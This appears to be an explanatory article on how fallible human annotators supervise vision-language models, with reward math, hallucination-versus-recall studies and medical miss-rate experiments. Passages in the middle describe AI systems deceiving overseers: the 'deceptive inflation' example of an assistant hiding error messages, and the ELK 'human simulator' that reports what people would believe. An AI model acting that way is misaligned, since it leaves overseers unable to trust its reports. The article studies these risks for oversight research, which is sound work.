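# Supervising what AI models say they see when human annotators may miss the detail

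## The problem: a true statement can be marked as a hallucination

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They sometimes describe things that an image does not show, an error known as hallucination. Developers rely largely on human annotators to catch these errors. Annotators label images or judge whether an image supports a model's statement about it. This works as long as the annotator notices at least as much in the image as the model detects.

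Suppose a model describes a photograph of a shopfront and mentions a woman behind the window, who is faintly visible among the reflections. The annotator doesn't notice her and marks the sentence as a hallucination. The resulting record is the same as if the model had made her up. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) found in *RePOPE* that the original annotators of the photographs in a standard hallucination benchmark had missed some objects, including people behind glass. Annotators also make the opposite mistake, letting a small invented detail pass because they cannot check it.

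This is a problem of scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Here, the model counts as stronger if it has detected even one detail that the annotator missed.

A perceptual claim is a statement that something is visible or recorded in an image, such as an object, a word, a count or a lesion. A hallucination is a perceptual claim that the image does not support, regardless of how an annotator judged it. A miss is an annotator's failure to see or record something that is in the image, and the miss rate is the share of details present in the image that an annotator fails to confirm. A false alarm is a model's finding that is wrong according to the labels in use. It may still be true, and it is called a confirmed false alarm once later or better evidence shows that it was true.

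The reference standard is whatever a scorer treats as the truth. The term comes from medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. For most photographs, the reference standard is a label that somebody typed or clicked. A biopsy, a later scan or a visit to the site can serve instead when the stakes are high enough to justify it.

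### How human judgements enter a model

*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the design that most recent vision-language models share. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model generates text from those numbers and the user's words. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its encoder receives one shrunken copy of the whole image plus overlapping crops at higher resolution, up to 8 crops during training and 24 in use. The model's input therefore differs from what the annotator sees. A crop may preserve faint text that a person viewing the whole photograph on a screen cannot read, while shrinking a very large image may erase a detail that a person could find by zooming in.

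Human judgements enter such a system as training labels, as preference ratings and as benchmark answers.

Training labels are examples of the text that the model should produce. For part of the Molmo2 data, annotators described short video clips aloud, software transcribed the recordings, and a language model tidied the text. For another part, a language model drafted answers to questions, and annotators accepted or refined them. Labels of this kind lack details that the annotators never mention. Clark and colleagues anticipated this and used an earlier model to add fine visual details to the captions. This fills gaps but also adds statements that no person made.

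Preference ratings come from people who compare answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback: annotators rank alternative outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people rated the same one. The developer then typically fits a reward model, a second network that predicts the rankings, and trains the original model to score well on it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, collected more than 120,000 ranked pairs of answers for images and video from over 50 annotators. A standard reward model learns from such pairs by minimising

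loss = −log σ( r(y_w | x) − r(y_l | x) )

Here x is the query with its image, y_w is the answer that the annotator preferred, y_l is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. If the annotator preferred the description without the woman behind the glass, the description that mentions her is y_l, and training lowers its score relative to the other's whether or not she is in the image.

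Zhang and colleagues had annotators rate visual faithfulness on a five-grade scale. The lowest grade covers references to non-existent objects, and the highest covers precise descriptions with useful additional details. A correct mention of a faint object could receive either grade, depending on whether the annotator notices the object.

Disagreements about perceptual claims, such as whether the woman stood behind the glass, usually have a right answer. By contrast, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is typically no "true label" when people compare texts, because annotators may legitimately prefer different things.

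Removing annotators from preference training does not solve the problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model without human preference labels, teaching it to score a web caption above an altered copy of the same caption. But captions also leave out details that their writers missed or didn't care to mention.

Benchmarks, the fixed tests behind published scores, use human judgements as their answer keys. In the SHEEP dataset, presented in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently mark the passages of each answer they consider hallucinated. Vázquez, Li and colleagues ran a competition on this dataset for software that detects hallucinations (*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026). Their answer key records the share of annotators who marked each character of an answer. If two of the three overlook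 the woman and mark the words that mention her, those words get a value of 0.67, and software that correctly leaves them unmarked loses points. One of the competition's measures counts a character as hallucinated if even one annotator marked it.

On other benchmarks, the annotators never see the model's claim. They label the image beforehand, and a program compares the model's answer with their labels. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Anything the model mentions that is missing from the graph counts as hallucinated. *CONCOR* (2026) warns that the labels in COCO, a large public collection of photographs, are not exhaustive, so a scorer may treat an unlabelled object as absent, and that small objects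 are more likely to be unlabelled. *CHiP* (2025), which presents a training method meant to reduce hallucination, used three human experts because incomplete annotations in one benchmark had caused errors in automatic grading.

### The four outcomes of checking a claim

A claim is true or false, and the annotator, or the list that the annotator left behind, accepts or rejects it.

| Claim | Annotator | Effect on training | Effect on a published score |
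|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accepts | Encourages reports of real details | Correct credit |
| True | Rejects (a miss) | Discourages reports of real details | Hallucination rate comes out too high |
| False | Accepts | Encourages invention | Hallucination rate comes out too low |
| False | Rejects | Discourages invention | Correct penalty |

The two kinds of mistake can cancel out in a published average, so the hallucination rate may be about right by accident. They do not cancel out in training, because both teach the model to say what the annotator would believe rather than what the image contains.

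The scoring rules also favour leaving details out. Mickus and colleagues assess whether an answer is true of the image, not whether it is complete, so a model is penalized for mentioning the woman if the annotator misses her, but never for omitting her. Li and colleagues do penalize omissions, but only of things in the annotated graph, so it is still safer for a model to omit an unlabelled detail than to mention it. Hedging partly avoids the problem, since the SHEEP guidelines tell annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". A hedged answer keeps the detail, but the user no longer learns whether the model had good grounds for it.

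### Sensitivity, precision and prevalence in one count

Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 100 contain a person behind glass. Prevalence, the share of images that contain the thing searched for, is 10%. A model reports such a person in 80 of those 100 photographs and in 20 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of things present that an observer or model finds, is 80%. Its precision, the share of positive claims that are true, is also 80%, because 80 of its 100 claims are true.

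An annotator now checks the 100 claims. She rejects all 20 false ones, but she also misses a quarter of the people who are really there, so she accepts 60 true claims and rejects 20. The published precision is 60%. She has recorded 40 hallucinations, twice the actual number, because 20 of them are true claims.

Measured sensitivity may not change. If the same annotator had labelled every photograph, and her misses were unrelated to the model's, her labels would include 75 of the 100 people and the model would have found 60 of those 75, which is still 80%. Measured sensitivity would be higher than real sensitivity if she and the model tended to overlook the same faint figures, because the hardest cases would be missing from her labels.

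The share of rejected claims that are true also depends on prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs contain a person behind glass, the same model makes 8 true claims and about 22 false ones, a precision of 27%. The same annotator rejects 2 true claims and all 22 false ones, so only 2 of the 24 rejected claims are true, compared with half before, even though her miss rate is unchanged. Sensitivity may also differ between settings. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that it is not a fixed property of a test, and that estimates of it also vary with the definition of the reference standard.

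### Why an annotator may fail to confirm a detail

Sometimes the annotator overlooks a visible detail. They could recognise the woman behind the glass and would agree at once that she is there if somebody pointed to her. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) lists radiology, cell counting, inventory inspection and aerial-image search as work that depends on exhaustive scanning. In any of these, a person can stop before looking at the right spot. Checking is also slow, and in the MM-RLHF project a question with long answers took more than eight minutes on average.

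Instructions can make annotators less likely to check small details. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models, told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. After this and other changes to the instructions, the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. Higher agreement makes a benchmark more consistent, but annotators can agree because none of them examined the background.

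Other details are visible only with magnification or expertise. A number plate may be legible at full resolution but blurred at the size of the annotator's window. A chest radiologist may recognise an early tumour in a shadow that a crowd worker cannot interpret. Pointing to the detail does not help much in these cases. The annotator needs an enlarged crop or training, or the developer needs a different annotator.

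A model may also respond to a pattern that no person can see, such as a faint statistical regularity that accompanies a disease and is spread over thousands of pixels. A specialist can't confirm the pattern by eye, even by enlarging the image, so only evidence from outside the image can support the model's claim. To an annotator who sees only the image, the claim looks the same as a confident invention.

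This last possibility is a problem for the definition of hallucination. Mickus and colleagues instruct annotators to mark factual claims as hallucinations if they cannot verify them from the image. The rule is sensible for everyday photographs because it denies models credit for lucky guesses. But if a model correctly describes a pattern that people cannot see, the rule would count its well-founded claim as a hallucination, because in practice annotators can verify only what a person can see in the image. That may suit a user who wants only descriptions she can check, but it would not suit a patient with an early tumour that annotators could not see.

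This problem does not include cases where the image is too ambiguous for anyone to tell whether a statement is true. In pilot work for *Multimodal RewardBench*, some annotators questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, when the picture did not clearly show which. An annotator who refuses to confirm "oil" in that case has not missed a visible detail, even if the liquid was oil.

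### "Not seen" and "not there"

An annotator's word is enough to establish that they did not see a detail, but not that the detail is absent from the image, or from the body or place in front of the camera. Establishing that it is absent takes either a search that would very probably have found it if it were there, or evidence that does not depend on the search.

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a rejection deserves. Let q be the probability that the claim is true before the annotator looks, and m the miss rate for details of that kind, and suppose that the annotator never accepts a false claim. After a rejection, the probability that the claim is true is

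qm / (qm + 1 − q)

With q at 0.8 and m at 0.25, as in the count above, the probability that a rejected statement is true is 0.5. For a large object in the foreground, m might be 0.02, and the probability drops to about 0.07, so the rejection is strong evidence that the statement is false. For a pattern that no person can see, m is 1 and the expression reduces to q, so the rejection gives no information about whether the statement is true.

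The miss rate is hard to measure because it depends on details that annotators failed to see. Measuring it takes a reference standard better than the annotators, and some protection against suggestion. Reviewers who know that a model reported a tumour may find one in noise, or may hardly look if they know that a colleague has dismissed the report. Blinded review guards against this by having reviewers judge an item without knowing who or what proposed it, or what label it already has. In their reporting checklist, Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to disclose whether the readers of a test knew the reference results, and whether the people who established the reference standard knew the test results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on that checklist with 18 new or modified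 items.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence. Experiments can directly measure how often human observers miss details, using images whose contents the experimenter already knows. In audits, people re-examine labelled collections, and follow-up of patients can settle findings that a second look could not. Case reports document individual findings that were first counted as errors. Tests of models address a separate question, whether a correct claim came from the image or was a good guess. Trials of zoom tools, multiple annotators, verification protocols and debate measure whether people can learn to confirm more true details without also accepting more invented ones.

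## What theory predicts when training labels omit real details

The same annotator does more harm as the model she checks gets better, and simple counting shows why. The earlier formula for a rejected claim assumed that she never accepts a false one. If she rejects false claims with probability s, and p is the model's precision and m her miss rate, the share of her rejections that fall on true claims is

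p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·s)

For 1,000 claims, with m = 0.3 and s = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Model's precision | True claims rejected | False claims rejected | Share of rejected claims that are true | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 475 | 24% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 270 | 95 | 74% | 63.5% |
| 0.98 | 294 | 19 | 94% | 68.7% |

The annotator works the same way in every row, but a better model makes fewer false claims for her to catch and more true ones for her to reject by mistake. She rejects about three false claims for every true one at a precision of 0.5, and about fifteen true claims for every false one at 0.98. Her mistaken rejections outnumber her correct ones once the precision p is above s/(m + s), which is 0.76 here. This threshold is higher for a more careful annotator, but even with a miss rate of 2%, about half of her rejections are mistakes at a precision of 0.98.

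Measured precision also becomes a poor guide. When the model's real precision rises from 0.9 to 0.98, it makes 80% fewer false claims, but its measured precision rises by only five points. Measured precision can't exceed 70% however good the model becomes, because the annotator rejects 30% of the model's true claims. A rival model that mentions only large objects might have a real precision of 0.9 and an annotator miss rate of 0.02, which would give it a measured precision of 89%. A developer who trusts the score would choose the rival over the model with a real precision of 0.98, although the rival makes five times as many false claims.

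The calculation holds m fixed, which probably understates how often the annotator misses the details that a better model adds. Those details are likely to be small or faint, since weaker models already report the obvious ones, and m is higher for such details.

### When silence pays better than a true claim

Suppose that training gives a model +1 for a claim that the annotator accepts, −c for a claim that she rejects, and 0 for leaving the detail out. If the model is certain of a detail, and right, its average reward for mentioning it is

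(1 − m) − c·m = 1 − m(1 + c)

This is negative when m > 1/(1 + c), so above that miss rate the model gets a higher average reward by staying silent. The average reward for an invented claim is 1 − s(1 + c), which is positive when s < 1/(1 + c).

The threshold miss rate is 0.5 with c = 1 and 0.25 with c = 3. At a miss rate of 0.3, a true claim therefore scores 0.4 on average with c = 1 and −0.2 with c = 3. A developer worried about hallucination has a reason to raise c, but doing so lowers the miss rate at which true claims stop earning a positive average reward. The harsher penalty also doesn't deter every invention. If annotators reject only 20% of false claims about some hard-to-check detail, an invented claim scores 0.6 on average with c = 1 and 0.2 with c = 3.

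Models are rarely certain. If a claim has probability q of being true, mentioning it pays when

q·m + (1 − q)·s < 1/(1 + c)

Suppose a model earns a reward when the annotator marks a detail it mentions as correct, a penalty c times as large when the annotator marks it wrong, and nothing for staying silent. With c = 1 and a perfect annotator, the model should mention a detail when the probability that it is real, q, is above 0.5. If the annotator misses 30% of real details (m = 0.3) and correctly rejects 95% of false ones (s = 0.95), q must be above 0.69. With c = 3 and the same annotator, the model should stay silent however confident it is.

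In preference training, annotators set c implicitly when they decide how much one unsupported detail should count against an otherwise good answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider wrongful rejections the milder error. They argue that wrongly accepting an answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting one only withholds reward. They worked on programming and logic problems, where the model has to give some answer. In the terms used here, c = 0 and the threshold is 1, so a true claim is worth making unless the annotator misses everything. Image description differs because the model can leave the detail out. Many training methods also compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. Under these methods, a description that earns nothing because of one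 faint detail becomes less likely if the descriptions without that detail earned something.

### The rule for doubtful cases

Annotators often can't tell whether a detail is there, and a project's guidelines then decide what they record. Let v be the share of details of some kind that an annotator can settle correctly, whichever way the truth lies, and let d be the probability that she rejects a claim she can't settle. Then

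m = (1 − v)·d and s = v + (1 − v)·d

The difference between s and m is v, whatever the guidelines say. Changing d raises or lowers both together.

Under "reject unless seen", d is 1. An annotator who can settle 60% of cases then has m = 0.4 and s = 1, so she rejects four in ten true claims and accepts no inventions. Under "accept unless contradicted", d is 0, and the same annotator has m = 0 and s = 0.6, so she rejects no true claims but accepts four in ten inventions. In either case, a penalty c can still separate true claims from inventions if 1/(1 + c) lies between m and s. This requires c below 1.5 under "reject unless seen" and above 0.67 under "accept unless contradicted".

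When the annotator can never settle a detail, v is 0, and true and invented claims earn the same average reward, 1 − d(1 + c). No penalty can then train the model to assert only the true ones. The strict rule trains it to leave out both, and the lenient rule trains it to assert both. Mickus and colleagues set a strict rule for unverifiable claims.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their model, an AI system observes the whole situation, while the human sees part of it and fills in the rest from her beliefs. Standard training then favours whatever behaviour looks best to her. If that behaviour is not actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, where the system appears to do better than it does, or overjustification, where it gives up some real value to make a good impression,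 or both.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the human assumes that no messages means success, training rewards hiding them, much as "accept unless contradicted" rewards invented details that nobody can check. In image description, overjustification might be a long list of chairs and windows that any annotator can confirm, in place of the one faint detail the user needed.

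Lang and colleagues also show that a developer who knows what the human sees and believes can sometimes recover the true values from her feedback, though in other cases an ambiguity remains. The same is true of counts of claims. If annotators accept a share a of all claims, the model's real precision is

p = (a − 1 + s) / (s − m)

In the second row of the table above, a is 0.635 and the formula returns 0.9. When s equals m, the verdicts carry no information, so the formula divides by zero. Even when the formula works, it corrects only the average and can't identify which rejected claims were true.

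### Random and systematic misses

A miss rate of 30% can arise in different ways. Annotators might overlook any person in a photograph with probability 0.3, through haste or fatigue. Or they might miss 2% of the people standing in the open and 95% of the people behind glass, which also averages about 30% if 30% of the people in the collection are behind glass.

Suppose a reward model is trained to predict the annotators' verdicts, and that annotators accept 5% of claims about invented people. If misses are random, the reward model predicts that annotators will accept about 70% of claims about real people. Individual errors average out over many similar images, and any cut-off between 5% and 70% separates real people from invented ones. More labels make the separation cleaner. Random misses can still make silence earn more reward than mentioning a real person if c is high, but the developer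 can fix that by lowering c.

If misses are systematic, the network learns that annotators accept 98% of claims about real people in the open but only 5% of claims about real people behind glass. Annotators also accept 5% of claims about invented people, so no cut-off can separate the woman behind the shop window from a woman who was never there. More labels only make these estimates more precise. Extra annotators don't help if they overlook the same people. Experts can also miss the same detail, as when pathologists label a slide containing a tumour as normal.

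### Reporting what is there or predicting what the annotator would say

A model trained on labels that systematically omit details can learn to answer a different question from the one its developers intended. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond and people check on the diamond through a camera. The system has a predictor, which works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

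Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers agree wherever people judge correctly. Their answers differ when a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false picture, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain a human mistake, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistake.

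A vision-language model could likewise learn to predict either whether a woman is behind the glass or whether an annotator would say so. Each label that omits her because annotators systematically miss such details favors the second possibility.

Christiano and colleagues consider taking the answers from someone who knows more than the observer, such as the person who carried out the trick. The equivalent for images is a photograph in which the experimenter placed the object. They object that the reporter could simulate a more careful human. That would be good enough for the woman behind the glass, since a careful human would find her, but the reporter would still omit a pattern that no person can see.

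They also consider penalising a reporter for complexity, computing time, or inconsistent answers to nearly identical inputs. A reporter that mentions tampering only when a human could detect it might give such inconsistent answers. For each penalty, they construct a case in which training might still favour a human simulator, though they consider their argument against the consistency penalty far from conclusive.

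The argument is open to several objections. Much of it assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, while real neural networks are messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a sound training method should work in the simple case too. More optimistic researchers expect a model trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly, because translating what it already represents is the natural solution. Christiano and colleagues don't refute this, but they want a method that works in the worst case, and they say nobody can yet rule out the human simulator. They also don't define what it means for a model to "know" something, and rely on clear cases instead. Clear cases are harder to find with images, since a model may mention a woman in a shop only because shops usually have people in them.

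Researchers also disagree about how much human error matters. Christiano and colleagues report that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that, for sufficiently powerful systems, the best fit to human labels will always involve a model of the human who gave them. They consider this the lesser problem and suggest remedies, such as penalising only answers that a human confidently judges to be wrong, having a second AI point out how the human might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. But they estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Annotators who systematically miss even 1% of faint details would far exceed that rate, so Yudkowsky's objection seems stronger for images.

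Some experimental evidence suggests that training a model to give false answers does not erase the true ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. But these models had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so their training favoured keeping the correct answer available. Training does not favour this when annotators correct a vision model every time it mentions a faint figure.

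### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Part of the damage comes from treating every unconfirmed detail as absent. Positive-unlabelled learning methods avoid this. They are designed for data in which some examples are reliably labelled "yes" and the rest, a mix of presences and absences, have no label.

Let g(x) be the probability that annotators confirm a person in image region x. An ordinary classifier can estimate g by learning to tell confirmed regions from all the others. If annotators never confirm an absent person, and confirm a real one with probability 1 − m whatever she looks like, then

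P(person present in x) = g(x) / (1 − m)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 regions contain a person and annotators miss 30% of those people. They confirm 70, and ordinary training treats the other 930 regions as empty, although 30 of them contain a person. If the classifier gives a region a 63% chance of being confirmed, the corrected probability that it contains a person is 0.63/0.7, or 90%. If annotators did not confirm a person there, the probability falls to 73%. A developer can then train on that region as a positive example with weight 0.73 and as a negative example with weight 0.27.

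This correction depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that annotators never confirm invented details, which makes the method a poor match for an "accept unless contradicted" rule. The second is that the developer knows m, or knows the prevalence and can calculate m from it.

The assumption that fails most often is that misses are unrelated to appearance. Suppose annotators miss 95% of people behind glass, and a region has a 90% chance of containing one. The classifier then learns a confirmation rate of 4.5%, and dividing by 0.7 gives about 6%. The method corrects for random misses but barely corrects for systematic ones. Dividing by 0.05, the right figure for people behind glass, would restore the 90%, but the developer would need a separate miss rate for each kind of detail.

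Treating rejections as missing labels also discards information, because some rejections are correct. A sensible compromise is to count a rejection as a "no" only when the annotator enlarged the right part of the image and found nothing, and to treat the rest as unlabelled.

### Fewer hallucinations, fewer details

If training against hallucination penalizes false claims but not omissions, it should also make models mention fewer real things. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested this on four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, which different groups had trained with preference methods to hallucinate less. Each version described 500 photographs from the COCO collection, and a program compared the objects it named with COCO's labels. Recall, or sensitivity, is here the share of labelled objects that a model names.

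| Version | Object mentions not in the labels | Recall | Kinds of object per description | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four versions hallucinate less than the original, but they also name fewer real objects. Their descriptions stay long, so a developer who checked only the word count would not notice the missing objects. None of the four was significantly better than the original on a measure that combines precision and recall.

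Lee then made the original model end its descriptions earlier, until its recall was as low as that of each trained version. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, stopping earlier alone reproduced 58 to 86% of the fall in hallucination, across two separate sets of 500 photographs. The rest looks like a real improvement, since at equal recall RLAIF-V's hallucination rate was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower than the original model's.

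Making the three trained versions write more recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall, and 94 to 96% of the extra mentions repeated objects that the description had already named. The original model's descriptions of the same photographs named about half of the objects that the trained versions missed, but they also contained errors. On the second set of photographs, only about 40% of the objects that the original model alone named were in the labels, though the true share may be somewhat higher because COCO's labels are incomplete. Even with a perfect annotator and c = 1, a claim with a 40% chance of being true is not worth making, so the model does best to drop the whole group, including the 40% that are true.

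These results support the prediction about caution but don't show that annotators' misses cause that caution, because the four training methods used automatic signals, such as another model's feedback or descriptions with hallucinations deliberately inserted. The recall figures also cover only objects that annotators labelled, so they don't measure any additional loss of faint, unlabelled objects.

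Methods that adjust a model while it is writing, without retraining it, show much the same pattern. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, compared six of them on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT, methods that produced a smaller share of descriptions with a hallucination also tended to have lower recall of real objects, with a correlation of 0.73, though over only a handful of methods. In the fine-grained perception category of a separate test of visual ability, only two of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one percentage point, and most got worse. The largest loss of recall comes from *FADE* (2026), which tested a method called VISTA on LLaVA-1.5. VISTA cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 49.8% to 19.2%, and recall fell from 80.6% to 62.6%.

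The trade-off between hallucination and recall can sometimes be avoided. Fazli and colleagues found two methods, CAAC and CEI, that reduced hallucination while preserving recall. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that most existing methods gain precision but noticeably reduce recall, while its own method, MESA, keeps recall relatively stable. A model that gets better at telling real objects from likely ones can improve both precision and recall. The payoffs above predict a loss only where the model is still unsure or the checker is still unreliable.

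None of these studies isolated the effect of annotators' misses. That would require training the same model twice, once on complete labels and once on labels with the small or faint objects removed, and then comparing what the two versions mention.

### Strong vision models trained on weaker labels

A small neural network that labels training images for a larger one is a closer substitute for a fallible annotator. When the larger network (the student) becomes more accurate than the smaller one (the teacher), researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by dividing the student's accuracy gain over the teacher by the gain it would have made with correct labels.

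In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the teacher and a much stronger model, DINO ViT-B/8, as the student. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the teacher was right 54.9% of the time. The student reached 66.8% when trained on the teacher's labels and 74.5% when trained on correct labels, so it closed about 60% of the gap even with the teacher's errors. Many of those errors evidently behaved like the random misses described above, and the student could average them out.

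The result changed when the teacher had to label images unlike those it had learned from:

| Images | Teacher | Student trained on teacher's labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Pathology slides from another hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

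On the pathology slides, the student could have reached 98% but stayed within a point of its teacher, and on the satellite images it did slightly worse than its teacher. Jeon and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of corruption on ImageNet photographs, and the student did worse than the teacher on 11. Human annotators are also weakest on material like this, which is both difficult and unfamiliar. But the comparison is loose, because the teacher assigns a category to a whole image, and a wrong category is a different error from an overlooked detail.

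*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a student model trained on a teacher model's labels. A minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture, can make up one share of the data the teacher was trained on and a different share of the data it labels. If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough labels. If they differ, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can vanish even with unlimited labels. An annotator who trained on clear photographs and then labels a collection full of reflections and shadows is in a similar position to the teacher.

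How closely the student follows its teacher also matters. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), which again used AlexNet as the teacher, students that departed further from the teacher's labels were more accurate. This is a concern for preference training, which pushes a model to agree with annotators as closely as possible.

Both groups that found failures also tried remedies. Jeon and colleagues trained the student on several teachers at once. The student started with images on which all the teachers agreed, then learned how much weight to give each teacher. With three teachers, it closed 16% of the gap on average across the three unfamiliar collections, compared with 2% for ordinary training. Most of the gap remained, and the method can favour a better teacher only if there is one. Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples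 it was most confident about and report consistent gains on several image benchmarks. This could backfire for faint details, because a student that has learned to copy its teacher's misses may be most confident where the teacher was systematically wrong.

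## Experiments on what trained observers miss

The calculations above used assumed miss rates. Most experiments that measure real miss rates come from medicine and from research on visual search, the study of how people look for a target among distractions. The observers usually get no hint about what each image contains, like annotators who list the objects in a photograph before any model has described it. Annotators who judge a model's claim have an easier task, because the claim tells them what to look for.

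### Tumour deposits in lymph nodes

CAMELYON16, a competition that ran from 2015 to 2016, compared how well software and pathologists found breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The test used 129 microscope slides, 49 of which contained tumour. The reference standard was unusually good. Two students outlined the tumour deposits, and a pathologist checked every slide. If a slide was difficult or looked clean, the team also used an antibody stain that makes tumour cells easy to recognise. The pathologists who took the test saw only the ordinary stain, so the organisers could count what they overlooked.

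One pathologist viewed the slides on a screen at high magnification, without a time limit, and marked each deposit they found. This took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes a slide. The pathologist never marked healthy tissue as tumour, but found only 72.4% of the deposits. The whole-slide result was higher, at 93.8%, because finding one deposit is enough to classify a slide correctly. The 72.4% figure is more relevant here because a perceptual claim often concerns a single detail.

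Eleven other pathologists examined the same slides through a microscope, with a flexible limit of two hours for the whole set, or less than a minute per slide. They rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumour". The organisers summarised the ratings as an area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with tumour gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen slide without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

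| Reader | Time for 129 slides | Tumour slides found | Clean slides recognised | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist, no time limit | About 30 hours | 93.8% | 98.7% | 0.966 |
| Eleven pathologists, two-hour limit (average) | 2 hours (median) | 62.8% | 98.5% | 0.810 |

On average, each of the eleven panel members missed tumour on about 18 slides and wrongly suspected it on about one. By the formula s/(m + s), if people with these error rates judged a model's claims, they would reject more true claims than false ones once the model's precision passed 0.73.

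Most of the misses were small deposits. The panel found 92.9% of the slides with a deposit at least 2 mm across, but only 38.3% of those whose largest deposit was smaller. Even the best panel member missed 37.1% of the slides with only small deposits. The scans were detailed enough to show these deposits. At about a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, a deposit 0.2 mm across spans some 800 pixels. But the deposits were small compared with the area a reader had to search.

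Seven of the 32 algorithms did significantly better than the panel of eleven pathologists, and the best had an AUC of 0.994. That algorithm could also find as many individual deposits as the pathologist who had no time limit, with about one false finding per 80 clean slides.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the slower reader was a single person working on a screen and the others used microscopes. The panel's habits may also have mattered. Dutch hospitals must apply the antibody stain to lymph nodes that look clean, so pathologists used to that safeguard have less reason to search all of the first slide.

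### Rare targets

Tumour was present on 38% of the CAMELYON16 slides, a far higher share than a pathologist would normally see. This probably lowered the panel's miss rate, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in laboratory searches in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which lowering prevalence alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40%.

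Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in real medical work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of an urban hospital. One of 14 radiologists read each mammogram, in a stream of patients, about 1% of whom had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to specialists, since all six radiologists found seven of them and at least one found each of the other eight.

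The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were taking part in an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when the patients seemed real.

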